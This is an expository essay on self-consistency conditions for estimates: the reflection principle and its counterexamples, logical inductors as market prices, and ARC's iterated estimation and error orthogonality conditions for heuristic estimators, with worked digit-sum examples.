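In a variant by Frank Arntzenius, you lose credence without losing any memory. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. You find yourself on the mountain path, so the monks will not alter your memories. But when you arrive, you cannot rule out that they planted your memories of the mountains, so you will be only 50% confident that you came that way.

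In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but you also know that he can make you certain of whatever he reports. Under Reflection, you should now be certain of heads on the supposition that you will later be certain of it, which ignores the chance that Persi is guessing. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find the principle implausible, partly because of cases like this.

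### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, still defended the principle but dropped the betting argument, which he thought rested on a possibly oversimplified theory of decisions. He considered a weather forecaster who issues a forecast in the evening and updates it the next morning. Suppose the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but his own manual would put the update below 20% whatever the overnight data turned out to be. His procedure is defective, and we can see this without considering bets.

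From this case van Fraassen drew a principle he called General Reflection. A person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold later. This looks much weaker than the original principle because it allows any value in the range. It also applies to vague opinions, such as the view that rain is two to three times as likely as not.

But for someone with precise probabilities, it leads back to the original principle. Consider a contract that comes into force only if her later credence in A is exactly x. It then pays 1 − x if A is true and costs her x if A is false. When the time comes, she will value the contract at zero. If her credence is x, the possible gain and loss balance, and otherwise the contract is void. The range of her possible later valuations is therefore the single number zero, so by General Reflection she must value the contract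 at zero now. Its present value is

P₀(A and P₁(A) = x) − x · P₀(P₁(A) = x).

Setting this to zero and dividing by P₀(P₁(A) = x) gives P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x, which is Reflection. Van Fraassen therefore still had to answer the counterexamples.

He answered the objection about forgetting by arguing that a sensible person will later have a definite opinion about how often she ate spaghetti at that time, but a completely vague one about any particular dinner. A completely vague opinion covers every probability from 0 to 1, so it includes her present certainty. He also argued that the states produced by drugs and hypnosis are not her opinions at all, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

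For milder influences, he appealed to integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict that he will become a materialist. If the deficiency will prevent him from keeping this commitment, his later state will again not count as an opinion.

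These replies save the principle by restricting what counts as a later opinion, but the restriction is hard to accept in the forgetting case. If someone can't remember what she ate on a particular evening, and she ate spaghetti on 10% of evenings, a 10% credence that she ate it that evening seems ordinary and reasonable.

### Stating the exception

Briggs instead wrote the exception into the principle. Qualified Reflection requires a person to match her later credence only if she is certain that whatever she learns will be true and that she will respond to it by conditionalization. Conditionalizing on new evidence means adopting the credences one already had on the supposition that the evidence is true. Given some idealising assumptions, including perfect knowledge of one's present credences, this restricted principle follows from the axioms of probability. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization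 of the Reflection Principle*, similarly reads van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning or other favourable changes of belief.

Few people are certain of both things, so Briggs added a rule for everybody else, called Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence would justify. In Persi's case, suppose he has convinced you that the coin landed heads. There is a 90% chance that he knew, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. The justified credence is 95%, so D is 0.05. Supposing that you will be certain of heads, you should therefore now be 95% confident of it. With LSQ, D normally cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves your present credence where it was.

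Distorted Reflection is true of anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms, because D equals the gap between r and the left-hand side. It therefore cannot reveal that a person is making a mistake. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which is useful because it breaks a hard calculation into easier ones. Distorted Reflection also shows that someone can satisfy Reflection while expecting to reason badly, if she thinks she is as likely to overrate her evidence as to underrate it.

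On this analysis, Reflection is right about one of its supposed counterexamples. A scientist at a small university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Luc Bovens used a version of this case to argue against Reflection, saying that expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. Briggs disagrees, arguing that the scientist should lower her confidence now if she expects to get true evidence and respond to it soundly.

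Van Fraassen had also argued that anyone who conditionalizes will satisfy Reflection. According to Briggs, Jonathan Weisberg found a mistake in this argument in 2007: it confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with the opinions she thinks she might reach. Weisberg's own derivation of Reflection also assumes she is certain both that she will conditionalize and that she will continue to know her own credences perfectly. Without that certainty, even a flawless Bayesian can violate Reflection, for example if she doubts her own future reasoning because she wrongly suspects that somebody has drugged her coffee.

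The Dutch book against violating Reflection still needs explaining, since a similar one supports conditionalization, which many of Reflection's critics accept. Briggs argues that a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt, which is the suspicion that one will be incoherent later. To tell them apart, we keep a person's bets fixed and ask how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which she has different credences. If the bets lose in all of them, as they do when she plans to violate conditionalization, her beliefs are incoherent. If she violates Reflection, the bets lose only where she has the credences that made her accept them. This reveals self-doubt, and a person who is about to take LSQ has good reason to doubt herself. In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Anna Mahtani objects that this test is too strict about what counts as coherent and classifies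 some cases of self-doubt wrongly.

### Trust without matching

Reflection has a further problem with experts who are less than certain that they deserve deference. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and point out that principles like Reflection become inconsistent for them. Suppose that p is the expert's complete set of credences. On that supposition, I am certain that her credences are p, so if I have to match her on every question, she must be certain of it too. An expert with any doubt about her own credences cannot meet this condition.

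The usual repair is New Reflection, which requires me to adopt the credences that the expert would have if she learned what her own credences were. This requirement is too weak, because I can satisfy it with respect to someone whose actual opinion is always badly wrong. Suppose she is 90% confident of tails whenever a coin has landed heads, and 90% confident of heads whenever it has landed tails. If she knew this pattern and learned that she was 90% confident of tails, she would conclude that the coin had landed heads, and so would I.

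Dorst and colleagues instead propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her opinions rather than one's own. The corresponding condition on credences is an inequality they call Total Trust. It requires that, for any quantity X and any number t, my estimate of X be at least t on the supposition that the expert's estimate is at least t. The confused coin-watcher fails this condition because my credence in heads is zero given that she is at least 90% confident of heads.

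An expert can pass this test without being right on average at every value she announces. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Alice, who forecasts better than we do. When she gives a 75% chance of rain, our own best estimate is 70%, but we would still rather let her decide for us.

Some made-up frequencies show how this is possible. Suppose Alice forecasts a 0%, 75% or 100% chance of rain equally often, and it rains on 0%, 70% and 100% of those days respectively. A ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Alice would buy it on the 75% days, losing 2 cents on average, and on the 100% days, gaining 28 cents. Delegating to her therefore gains an average of nearly 9 cents a day over all days. Without her forecasts, we could either never buy, which earns nothing, or always buy, which loses about 15 cents a day on average. Delegating also does at least as well as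 either fixed choice at every other price. But if we can hear her forecast before we choose, we should correct her 75% to 70% and refuse the ticket on those days.

Alice's errors are therefore partly predictable, but she still deserves deference. A heuristic estimator with the same fault would violate ARC's principle, which requires more of an estimator than being better informed than its user.

This kind of trust is closely related to the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects free evidence to make her decisions worse. For someone choosing whether to look at evidence, deferring to her later self amounts to preferring to look before she decides. Kevin Dorst's earlier paper *Evidence* defended a related principle, called Trust, on these grounds, and traced puzzles about evidence concerning one's own evidence to cases where Good's result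 fails. The condition also gives the right answer in the counterexamples, since nobody would let her drugged self decide whether to jump off a roof, or let a self who has forgotten the meal bet on what was for dinner.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

None of these principles yet applies to the digit sum, because they assume that a person learns facts about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how learning such facts differs from working something out, using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then only an observation can help. But if we are unsure because the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we haven't done the calculation, we can reduce our uncertainty just by thinking.

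Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true and the second false. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She must be certain of every mathematical truth that follows from her axioms, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to Good in 1950.

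Such a reasoner would estimate the sum of the twenty square-root digits at 78 from the start. Her estimate satisfies the law of iterated expectations, but only trivially, because it never changes. The law places no constraint on a mathematician who starts at 90 and moves to 90.5 after the first calculation. Several people have proposed dropping the requirement on A and B until somebody has proved the implication, but this leaves open what probabilities to assign in the meantime.

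### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial solution in which a reasoner's probabilities are prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on day n, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a program slowly proves theorems, and its growing list of theorems determines which shares pay out.

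The traders in this market are also programs. Each day a trader uses the prices to compute what to buy and sell. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

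Suppose the market keeps pricing the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents as n grows. A trader can sell a share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle the sentence, and then sell another. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader makes 5 cents a share on average, and it can limit its losses by keeping its stakes small. Its profits would grow without bound, so a logical inductor cannot keep charging 15 cents. Its prices must approach 10 cents, unless the digits have a pattern that an efficient program can find.

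Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute such prices. Each day it admits more traders from a list of all possible traders and pools their orders into one firm. Each trader has a budget and must stop trading once it has lost its money. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm has almost nothing to gain that day. Such prices always exist because the rules require orders to change continuously as prices change. If the firm would buy a share at a low price and sell it at a high one, then at some price in between it would do neither. Traders that have predicted well have more money, so they influence later prices more.

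This weakens the old requirement that no Dutch book be possible. The market may even be certain to lose money, as long as no efficient trader can make it lose an unlimited amount.

### What a logical inductor expects of itself

Sentences in the formal language can describe the market's own algorithm, so the market also sets prices for claims about its future prices. Pₙ denotes the market's probabilities on day n, and Eₙ denotes its expected value on that day for any number that a formula defines. The symbol m denotes a later day, chosen by a fixed rule for each n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the following holds as n grows, for any sequence of sentences φₙ or of bounded quantities Xₙ that a program can efficiently list.

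- Expected future expectations: the difference between Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)) approaches zero.
- No expected net update: the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)) approaches zero.
- Self-trust: on the supposition that Pₘ(φₙ) will be above some number p, the market's present probability for φₙ is, in the limit, at least p.

The first two are versions of the law of iterated expectations for a reasoner who learns by computing. Another theorem resembles the projection law. If the later error, Xₙ − Eₘ(Xₙ), is multiplied by any weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can calculate from the prices up to day m, the present expected value of the product approaches zero. Self-trust is an inequality with a threshold, like the condition Dorst and colleagues later proposed for experts.

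These results hold because a trader could otherwise exploit the market with a trade much like van Fraassen's Dutch book. Suppose φₙ costs 50 cents today, and the market's expected value for its price on day m is 60 cents. The trader buys φₙ for 50 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a contract that pays φₙ's price on day m. On day m, the trader sells φₙ at that price and settles the contract with the money. It keeps 10 cents whether the price has gone up or down, and whether or not φₙ is true. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader could repeat the trade forever at no risk, which is impossible against a logical inductor.

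The exact statement of self-trust avoids a paradox by replacing the sharp threshold at p with a narrow band in which the condition takes effect gradually. Suppose a sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents. Its share is worth a dollar if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. No price is right, but the market's prices for a sequence of such sentences move so close to 50 cents that efficient traders cannot profit from the difference.

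Drugging and forgetting have no obvious counterpart here, because the later prices come from the same algorithm and the list of proved theorems only gets longer.

### Why this falls short of a heuristic estimator

All of these guarantees concern the limit. The definition permits any finite number of 10-cent gaps, because the market's total loss from them is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that replacing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with arbitrary ones still leaves a logical inductor. The theorems therefore do not rule out absurd estimates for a single problem, such as the digit sum, during the first billion days. The known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

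The other difficulty is how a logical inductor learns. Its price for a sentence changes because traders who did well on earlier sentences have gained influence, or because the theorem-prover has added something to its list. It does not take a particular argument π as input, so there is no direct way to find the estimate that π alone would support. The market does price one sentence conditional on another, so we could get an estimate of the digit sum given that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. But the heuristic argument for counting twin primes is a way of reasoning and cannot be reduced to a single supposition. Its weight in the market would depend on how much money traders who reason that way had made on earlier questions. A heuristic estimator would have to give a new argument its proper weight the first time it received it, without any record of how similar arguments had performed.

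## What do iterated estimation and error orthogonality require?

The theorems about logical inductors relate present prices to future prices, but only in the limit. A heuristic estimator needs a similar consistency on a single problem, between its estimate from a few arguments and its estimate from more of them. Both of ARC's conditions express this by constraining what G estimates about its own estimates, so G must be able to take its own estimates as input.

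### An estimate of an estimate

Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains how an estimator G could estimate its own estimates. The thesis deals with estimators for boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that output 0 or 1. An estimate G(C | Π) of a circuit C is not itself a circuit, so Neyman proposed letting G accept any computer program that outputs a real number. G(C | Π) is then a program with no inputs that runs G on C and Π and outputs the result. This program may take a long time to run, but that is not a problem, because G only has to estimate its output.

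We can now put one G inside another. Iterated estimation requires that for every expression Y, and for all sets of arguments Π and Π′ such that Π contains Π′,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The vertical bar means "given", as in conditional expectations, and the prime marks a second set of arguments. The left-hand side is G's estimate, given only Π′, of what G would estimate for Y given all of Π. The right-hand side is G's estimate of Y given only Π′.

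In the square-root example, Y is the sum of twenty digits, and π₁₀₁ proves that the first of them is 5. With π₁₀₁ alone, the estimate of Y is 90.5. Iterated estimation says that G's estimate of its next estimate, the one it would make with π₁₀₂ as well, should also be 90.5:

G(G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁) = 90.5.

We can check that this is reasonable. If the second digit is d, the next estimate will be 5 + d + 18 · 4.5, or 86 + d. This ranges from 86 to 95 and averages 90.5 if the ten digits are equally likely. The second digit is 4, so the next estimate is 90. G's estimate of it was off by 0.5, which the condition allows.

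In this example, the expression G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) includes the proof π₁₀₂, so an estimator that read the proof could work out that the answer is 90. Neyman gave this as a reason for scepticism, since the outer G has to be "blinded" to arguments in its own input. He replied that G should behave this way anyway, because it is not supposed to discover properties of a program beyond those identified in its arguments. Christiano and colleagues add that processing and combining arguments is difficult in general, so G should do it only for the arguments it has been given.

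The condition applies only when Π contains Π′. If the outer G had π₁₀₁ and the inner G had no arguments, the outer G should estimate the inner estimate at 90 and Y at 90.5. The two values should differ because the outer G has information that the inner one lacked.

If G is linear, we can rewrite iterated estimation as a statement about errors:

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π′) = 0.

Y − G(Y | Π) is the error of the estimate based on Π, and it is positive when the estimate is too low. The condition requires an estimator given some or all of the arguments in Π to estimate this error as zero.

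The faulty estimator described earlier starts with 4.5 for every digit and, once it has a proof of one digit, switches to 4.8 for the others. Its initial estimate of the sum is 90. After it reads π₁₀₁, its estimate will be the first digit plus 19 · 4.8. It initially estimates the first digit at 4.5, so it should predict that its next estimate will be 95.7. It violates iterated estimation unless it ignores this calculation and predicts 90.

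### Error orthogonality

Iterated estimation can miss errors that cancel out on average. Suppose an estimator is given π₁₀₁ and moves its estimate of the sum twice as far as it should. If π₁₀₁ is d, the new estimate is 90 + 2(d − 4.5). This is 81 for a digit of 0, 91 for a 5 and 99 for a 9, when the right estimates are 85.5, 90.5 and 94.5. The new estimate averages 90 over the ten possible digits, so with no arguments the estimator can correctly put its next estimate at 90. But the error can be predicted from the digit, because the estimate is too high whenever the digit is 5 or more and too low otherwise.

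Error orthogonality is meant to exclude this. It requires that for all expressions X and Y, and for all sets of arguments Π, Π₁ and Π₂ such that Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The formula has three parts.

- Y − G(Y | Π) is the error in G's estimate of Y, given all the arguments in Π.
- G(X | Π₁) is G's estimate of some other quantity X, given some or all of the same arguments.
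- The outer G, which has only the arguments in Π₂, estimates the product of the two.

Π₁ and Π₂ may overlap, be identical or have nothing in common, as long as both lie within Π. The formula has the same form as the projection law, with estimates from G in place of expected values.

### Covariance without randomness

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Normally the averages are taken over something that varies, such as a group of people or repeated rolls of a die. The sixth digit of √101 is fixed at 5 and the sum of the twenty digits is fixed at 78, so in the ordinary sense their covariance is zero.

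Christiano and colleagues therefore use a subjective covariance, which depends on what an observer knows. For an observer whose knowledge consists of the arguments π, the subjective covariance of A and B is

G(AB | π) − G(A | π) · G(B | π).

For example, let A and B both be the sixth digit of √101, so that their covariance is the digit's variance. An observer with no arguments treats the digits 0 to 9 as equally likely. The average of their squares is 28.5 and the square of their average is 20.25, so the subjective covariance is 8.25. An observer with π₁₀₁ knows that the digit is 5, so the subjective covariance is 25 − 5 · 5 = 0.

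In error orthogonality, A is the error in the estimate of Y and B is the estimate of X. If G satisfies linearity and iterated estimation, the outer G estimates the error as zero, so the second term of the subjective covariance disappears. Error orthogonality then requires the subjective covariance to be zero, which means that the estimate of X does not help predict the error.

### Four cases

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the condition with four cases. In all of them Y is the sum of the twenty digits and X is the sixth digit of √101.

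| Arguments for the estimate of Y (Π) | Arguments for the estimate of X (Π₁) | Arguments of the outer G (Π₂) | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 |

When all three sets contain π₁₀₁, the outer G can treat the estimate of X as the constant 5. It also estimates both Y and the inner estimate of Y as 90.5. The estimated error is therefore zero, and so is its product with 5.

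If the outer G has no arguments, it does not have the value of the digit d. But whatever d is, the estimate of X will be d and the estimate of Y will be d + 85.5, so the error will be the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. Knowing d doesn't help predict those digits, so for each possible d the best estimate of the error is zero, and so is the best estimate of the error times d.

The conditions do not apply to the other two cases, because Π is empty and so cannot contain π₁₀₁. Suppose that only the outer G has π₁₀₁. It estimates Y at 90.5, while the inner estimates, made without arguments, are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X. The estimated product is (90.5 − 90) · 4.5 = 2.25. This is not a covariance, since both inner estimates are constants to the outer G and their subjective covariance with anything is therefore zero. The product is positive because the outer estimate of Y is 0.5 higher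 than the inner one. If the digit had been 4 instead of 5, the product would have been −2.25.

Now suppose that only the estimate of X uses π₁₀₁. The estimate of Y is fixed at 90, and the outer G, which has no arguments, is uncertain about the digit. A high digit raises both the estimate of X and the true sum, so the outer G should expect 90 to be too low when the estimate of X is high. Christiano and colleagues say only that the product is positive, but we can calculate it if we treat the ten digits as equally likely. For a digit d, the expected error is d − 4.5, so the product is d(d − 4.5). Its average is 28.5 − 4.5 · 4.5 = 8.25, the variance of the digit.

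Neither result counts against the estimator. It made its estimate without π₁₀₁, so we should expect someone who has that proof to be able to improve on the estimate. The overreacting estimator is different because it did have π₁₀₁. For a digit d, its expected error is −(d − 4.5), so an outer G with no arguments should estimate the product as −8.25. All the sets here are within Π, so the overreacting estimator violates error orthogonality.

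### Correcting a predictable error

A non-zero product means that we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X. To see why, write e for the error in the estimate of Y and x for the estimate of X. If we add cx to the estimate of Y, for some number c, the error becomes e − cx. Its square is

e² − 2c · ex + c² · x².

By linearity, the outer G's estimate of this expression is its estimate of e², minus 2c times its estimate of ex, plus c² times its estimate of x². If the estimate of x² is positive, the total is smallest when c equals the estimate of ex divided by the estimate of x². Under error orthogonality, the estimate of ex is zero, so the best c is zero and no multiple of x helps. Christiano and colleagues prove the corresponding result for averages over a set of problems.

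When only the outer G has π₁₀₁, the best c is 2.25/4.5², or 1/9. Adding one ninth of 4.5 to the estimate of 90 gives 90.5, which is the right estimate given the proof.

When only the estimate of X uses π₁₀₁, the best c is 8.25/28.5, or about 0.29. This lowers the expected squared error of the sum from 165 to about 162.6. The improvement is small because the correction 0.29d is never negative, so it raises the estimate even when the digit is low. If we can also add a constant, the best correction is d − 4.5, which lowers the expected squared error to 156.75. The corrected estimate is then 85.5 + d, which is what G should return once it has π₁₀₁, so removing the predictable part of the error has the same effect as accounting for the missing argument.

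For the overreacting estimator, the best correction of this kind subtracts d − 4.5, which undoes the overreaction. The estimator could have made this correction itself, since it had the digit. Π has to contain Π₁ because a predictable error is a fault only if the information that predicts it was available when G made the estimate.

### Neither condition implies the other

Error orthogonality looks like the more general condition. The projection law turns into the law of iterated expectations when X = 1, so we might expect the same substitution to work here. It gives

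G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

To get iterated estimation from this, we need to remove the factor G(1 | Π₁). The correct-constants condition guarantees that G returns 1 when it estimates the number 1. But the outer G receives a program that runs G on 1, not the program's output, and no condition so far requires it to treat that program as equal to 1. Linearity doesn't help, because it only lets us take out numbers, not expressions that happen to equal them.

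Christiano and colleagues note that an extra assumption would close the gap. For every expression Z and all sets of arguments Π₁ and Π₂, we could require

G(Z · G(1 | Π₁) | Π₂) = G(Z | Π₂).

With this assumption the factor disappears, and iterated estimation follows by linearity. In the other direction, the overreacting estimator's errors average zero, as iterated estimation requires, but are still correlated with something the estimator already has.

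### Pulling out known factors

Neyman's thesis contains iterated estimation but not error orthogonality. Its second condition comes from a different rule about conditional expectations: if the available information determines X, then the expected value of XY is X times the expected value of Y. He called the corresponding condition on G "pulling out known factors". In the notation of the 2024 paper, which restates it, it says that whenever Π contains Π′,

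G(G(X | Π′) · Y | Π) = G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π).

In iterated estimation, the outer G has at most as many arguments as the inner one. Here it has at least as many, so it should be able to treat the inner estimate as a known constant. For example, let Π′ contain π₁₀₁ and let Π contain π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂. The inner estimate of the first digit is 5 and the outer estimate of the sum is 90, so the outer estimate of 5 times the sum should be 450.

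If the outer G has fewer arguments than the inner one, we cannot pull out the factor. With no arguments, the outer G should average d(d + 85.5) over the ten possible values of the digit d, which gives 413.25. Multiplying the separate estimates, 4.5 and 90, gives 405. The difference, 8.25, is the subjective covariance of the digit and the sum.

In probability theory, this rule and the law of iterated expectations together imply the projection law. For G, the same argument works if the outer G has all the arguments in Π, but it has a gap if the outer G has only a smaller set, Π₂. In the first case, pulling out G(X | Π₁) leaves it multiplied by G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π). That factor is zero by linearity and iterated estimation, so error orthogonality holds. In the second case, write Z for the product of the error and the estimate of X. By iterated estimation, G(Z | Π₂) equals G(G(Z | Π) | Π₂). The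 inner program outputs zero, as just shown, but the outer G has fewer arguments, so it has to estimate that output and might not return zero. The same gap appeared with G(1 | Π₁).

### The limits of the analogy

These derivations are difficult because a conditional expectation depends only on the values of a quantity, whereas G works with expressions. In probability theory we can always replace 2 · 2 with 4, or a program with its output, but for G each such replacement needs an argument or a further condition.

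G is also not defined in terms of a probability distribution. The laws of conditional expectation are theorems about averages, whereas G(Y | Π) is a single number returned by an algorithm, and the two conditions are requirements the algorithm might not meet. We averaged over ten possible digits to describe how a sensible estimator might reason, but the definitions don't require G to store a list of possible digits or assign them probabilities.

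A conditional expectation is the same however the observer learned the information. G, by contrast, receives particular arguments, and two different proofs that the first digit is 5 are separate arguments. Neither condition directly requires G to give the same estimate for both, because neither set of arguments contains the other.

Saying that G reaches its first estimate of 90 from the empty set of arguments is a simplification. Christiano and colleagues note that G would probably need a short argument that there are twenty digits and that each should be estimated at 4.5. By that standard, G would presumably also need an argument about its own workings to estimate its own output. Yet iterated estimation requires G to get that estimate right for every set Π′, including sets that contain no such argument. This is hard to reconcile with Neyman's reply about blinding, which was that G should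 learn nothing about a program beyond what is in the arguments it is given.

Some basic properties of averages may not carry over. The average of numbers between 0 and 1 always lies between 0 and 1, so we would expect G's estimate of the probability that a circuit outputs 1 to lie in that range too. If G respects proofs, we can ensure this for any one circuit by giving G a proof for that circuit. But Neyman proved that no efficient estimator can be linear, respect proofs and keep its estimates in the range for every circuit and every set of arguments unless P = PP, which most computer scientists believe is false. One could use such an estimator to count the solutions of arbitrary logical formulas quickly.

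The Alignment Research Center describes iterated estimation and error orthogonality as mainly "soundness" conditions, meaning that they require G's estimates to be consistent with each other. A Bayesian's estimates are automatically consistent in this way, but we would have to impose this consistency on G directly. An algorithm could have it without reasoning as a Bayesian does.

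## Can an estimator meet both requirements and still reason badly?

Both of ARC's conditions apply only to expressions that contain one of G's own estimates, and a programmer could write separate code for such expressions. When G had to estimate G(Y | Π) from a smaller set of arguments Π′, this code would return G(Y | Π′), which is the value iterated estimation requires. G would then meet that condition even if it estimated everything else badly.

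The special rule could hide a fault like that of the digit estimator, which raises its guess for the remaining digits as soon as it has one proof. With the rule, this estimator predicts that its next estimate will be 90, the same as its present one. It now meets iterated estimation, even though its estimate still tends to jump when the proof arrives.

A similar rule satisfies error orthogonality. Whenever one of G's own estimates appears inside an expression, G can replace it with its present estimate of the same quantity and treat that number as a constant. The error Y − G(Y | Π) then becomes the present estimate of Y minus itself, which is zero, and so is its product with anything else. But this discards information. Suppose G has no arguments and must estimate the digit sum multiplied by the estimate it would give for the first digit once it had read π₁₀₁. The rule gives 405, the product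 of the two separate estimates, but the sensible answer is 413.25, which includes the covariance between the two factors.

Christiano and colleagues themselves raised the objection about special rules in the 2024 paper. They want G to meet the conditions because of how it estimates in general. They compare the special rule to a trick that someone could build into a proof verifier. A verifier V takes a statement x and a purported proof π, and accepts or rejects. Consider the statement "if V accepts π as a proof of x, then x is true". This has a proof for every x and π. If V accepts π, then π proves x, and the statement follows. If V rejects π, a step-by-step record of V's run shows that it does, and the statement is true because its "if" part is false. V should check these proofs the way it checks any others, without a rule that recognises and accepts them.

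The comparison is imperfect because a correct verifier already accepts these proofs, so the trick would add nothing. In G, the special rule can hide inconsistencies in the ordinary estimates.

### Does respect for proofs block the special rule?

Christiano and colleagues left open whether a special rule would still work in an estimator that must also be linear and respect proofs. Linearity seems manageable, since the rule can apply to each inner estimate within a sum, but respecting proofs is harder.

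Suppose G has a proof ρ that it would estimate the digit sum at 94.5 if it also had π₁₀₄. Respect for proofs then requires G to predict that its next estimate will be 94.5. The special rule returns the present estimate, which is still 90 if G makes no other use of ρ. Both requirements can hold only if ρ also raises the present estimate to 94.5. A Bayesian would make that change, because she should already believe what she knows she would believe with more information. A special rule that left G's ordinary estimates alone would therefore fail in this case.

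This does not settle the question, because the proof ρ has to describe what G returns for a set of arguments that includes ρ itself. Whether such a proof can exist depends on how G's formal language describes sets of arguments.

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues discussed a related idea, an estimator that trusts itself. Evidence that a persuasive argument exists would change its estimate even before anyone found the argument. Proof systems cannot trust themselves in the corresponding way, because by Löb's theorem a system can prove "if x has a proof, then x is true" only if it can already prove x. Christiano and colleagues thought that a heuristic estimator might avoid this limit, because it could treat the existence of an argument as a reason that later arguments may overturn, without accepting the "if–then" statement. They added that nobody can properly investigate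 this kind of self-trust without a clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

### An estimator that never revises

An estimator can meet both conditions while ignoring its arguments. The following example is not ARC's, but we can check it in a few lines. The estimator works through an expression piece by piece.

- For a number, it returns that number.
- For a sum or a product, it adds or multiplies its estimates of the parts.
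- For one of its own estimates, G(Y | Π), it returns what it would return for Y.
- For anything else it returns a fixed default, such as 4.5 for a decimal digit.

None of these rules uses the arguments, so G(Y | Π) is the same number for every Π. Call this number g(Y). Iterated estimation holds because

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = g(Y) = G(Y | Π′).

Error orthogonality holds because

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = (g(Y) − g(Y)) · g(X) = 0.

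The estimator also meets most of the requirements from 2022. It returns the right value for constants, is linear, and does not depend on the order or repetition of arguments. No argument changes its estimates, so irrelevant ones don't either. It applies the presumption of independence, even where an argument has shown a relation. It fails only the requirement to respect proofs. Given proofs of all twenty digits, which together establish that the sum is 78, it still returns 90 and estimates its own error at zero.

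A Bayesian who never receives evidence also keeps the same estimate forever, and her estimates satisfy the laws of conditional expectation. Her estimate is reasonable because she has no evidence to use, whereas the estimator has twenty proofs and does not use them. The two conditions cannot reveal this failure because they only compare G's estimates with each other, never with the true value of Y.

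### What the conditions imply for simple inputs

This derivation doesn't depend on the default of 4.5. With a default of 7 for every digit, the estimator would put the digit sum at 140 and still meet both conditions.

This illustrates the other objection that Christiano and colleagues raised. Someone who is looking for a good estimator needs requirements that determine what it should return for simple inputs. Correct constants does this for the number 2, and linearity gives the estimate of X + Y once we have estimates of X and Y. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation or error orthogonality has G's own program inside the expression. For example, iterated estimation requires

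G(G(2 · 2 | π) | ∅) = G(2 · 2 | ∅).

The left-hand side is an estimate of the output of a program that contains all of G's code. The equation therefore gives a designer little guidance until somebody has written that code, and checking it afterwards means analysing how a complicated algorithm estimates its own behaviour. These two objections led Christiano and colleagues to try a different kind of requirement, on an estimator's average error over many problems.

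### An estimator that respects proofs

Requiring respect for proofs rules out the estimator that never revises, but it does not guarantee good reasoning either. Neyman constructed a polynomial-time estimator that is linear and respects proofs. It estimates the share of inputs for which a boolean circuit outputs 1. Here, linearity means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates for the two circuits produced by fixing one input bit at 0 and at 1.

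The only arguments this estimator uses are proofs of linear inequalities, such as a proof that a circuit outputs 1 on at most half of its inputs. It works in four steps.

1. It checks each argument and lists the inequalities that have valid proofs.
2. It adds equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different input bits fixed.
3. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, to find estimates that satisfy the whole list.
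4. If the question is about a version of a circuit that isn't on the list, it extends the estimates to that version with a simple linear model of the circuit's output on each input.

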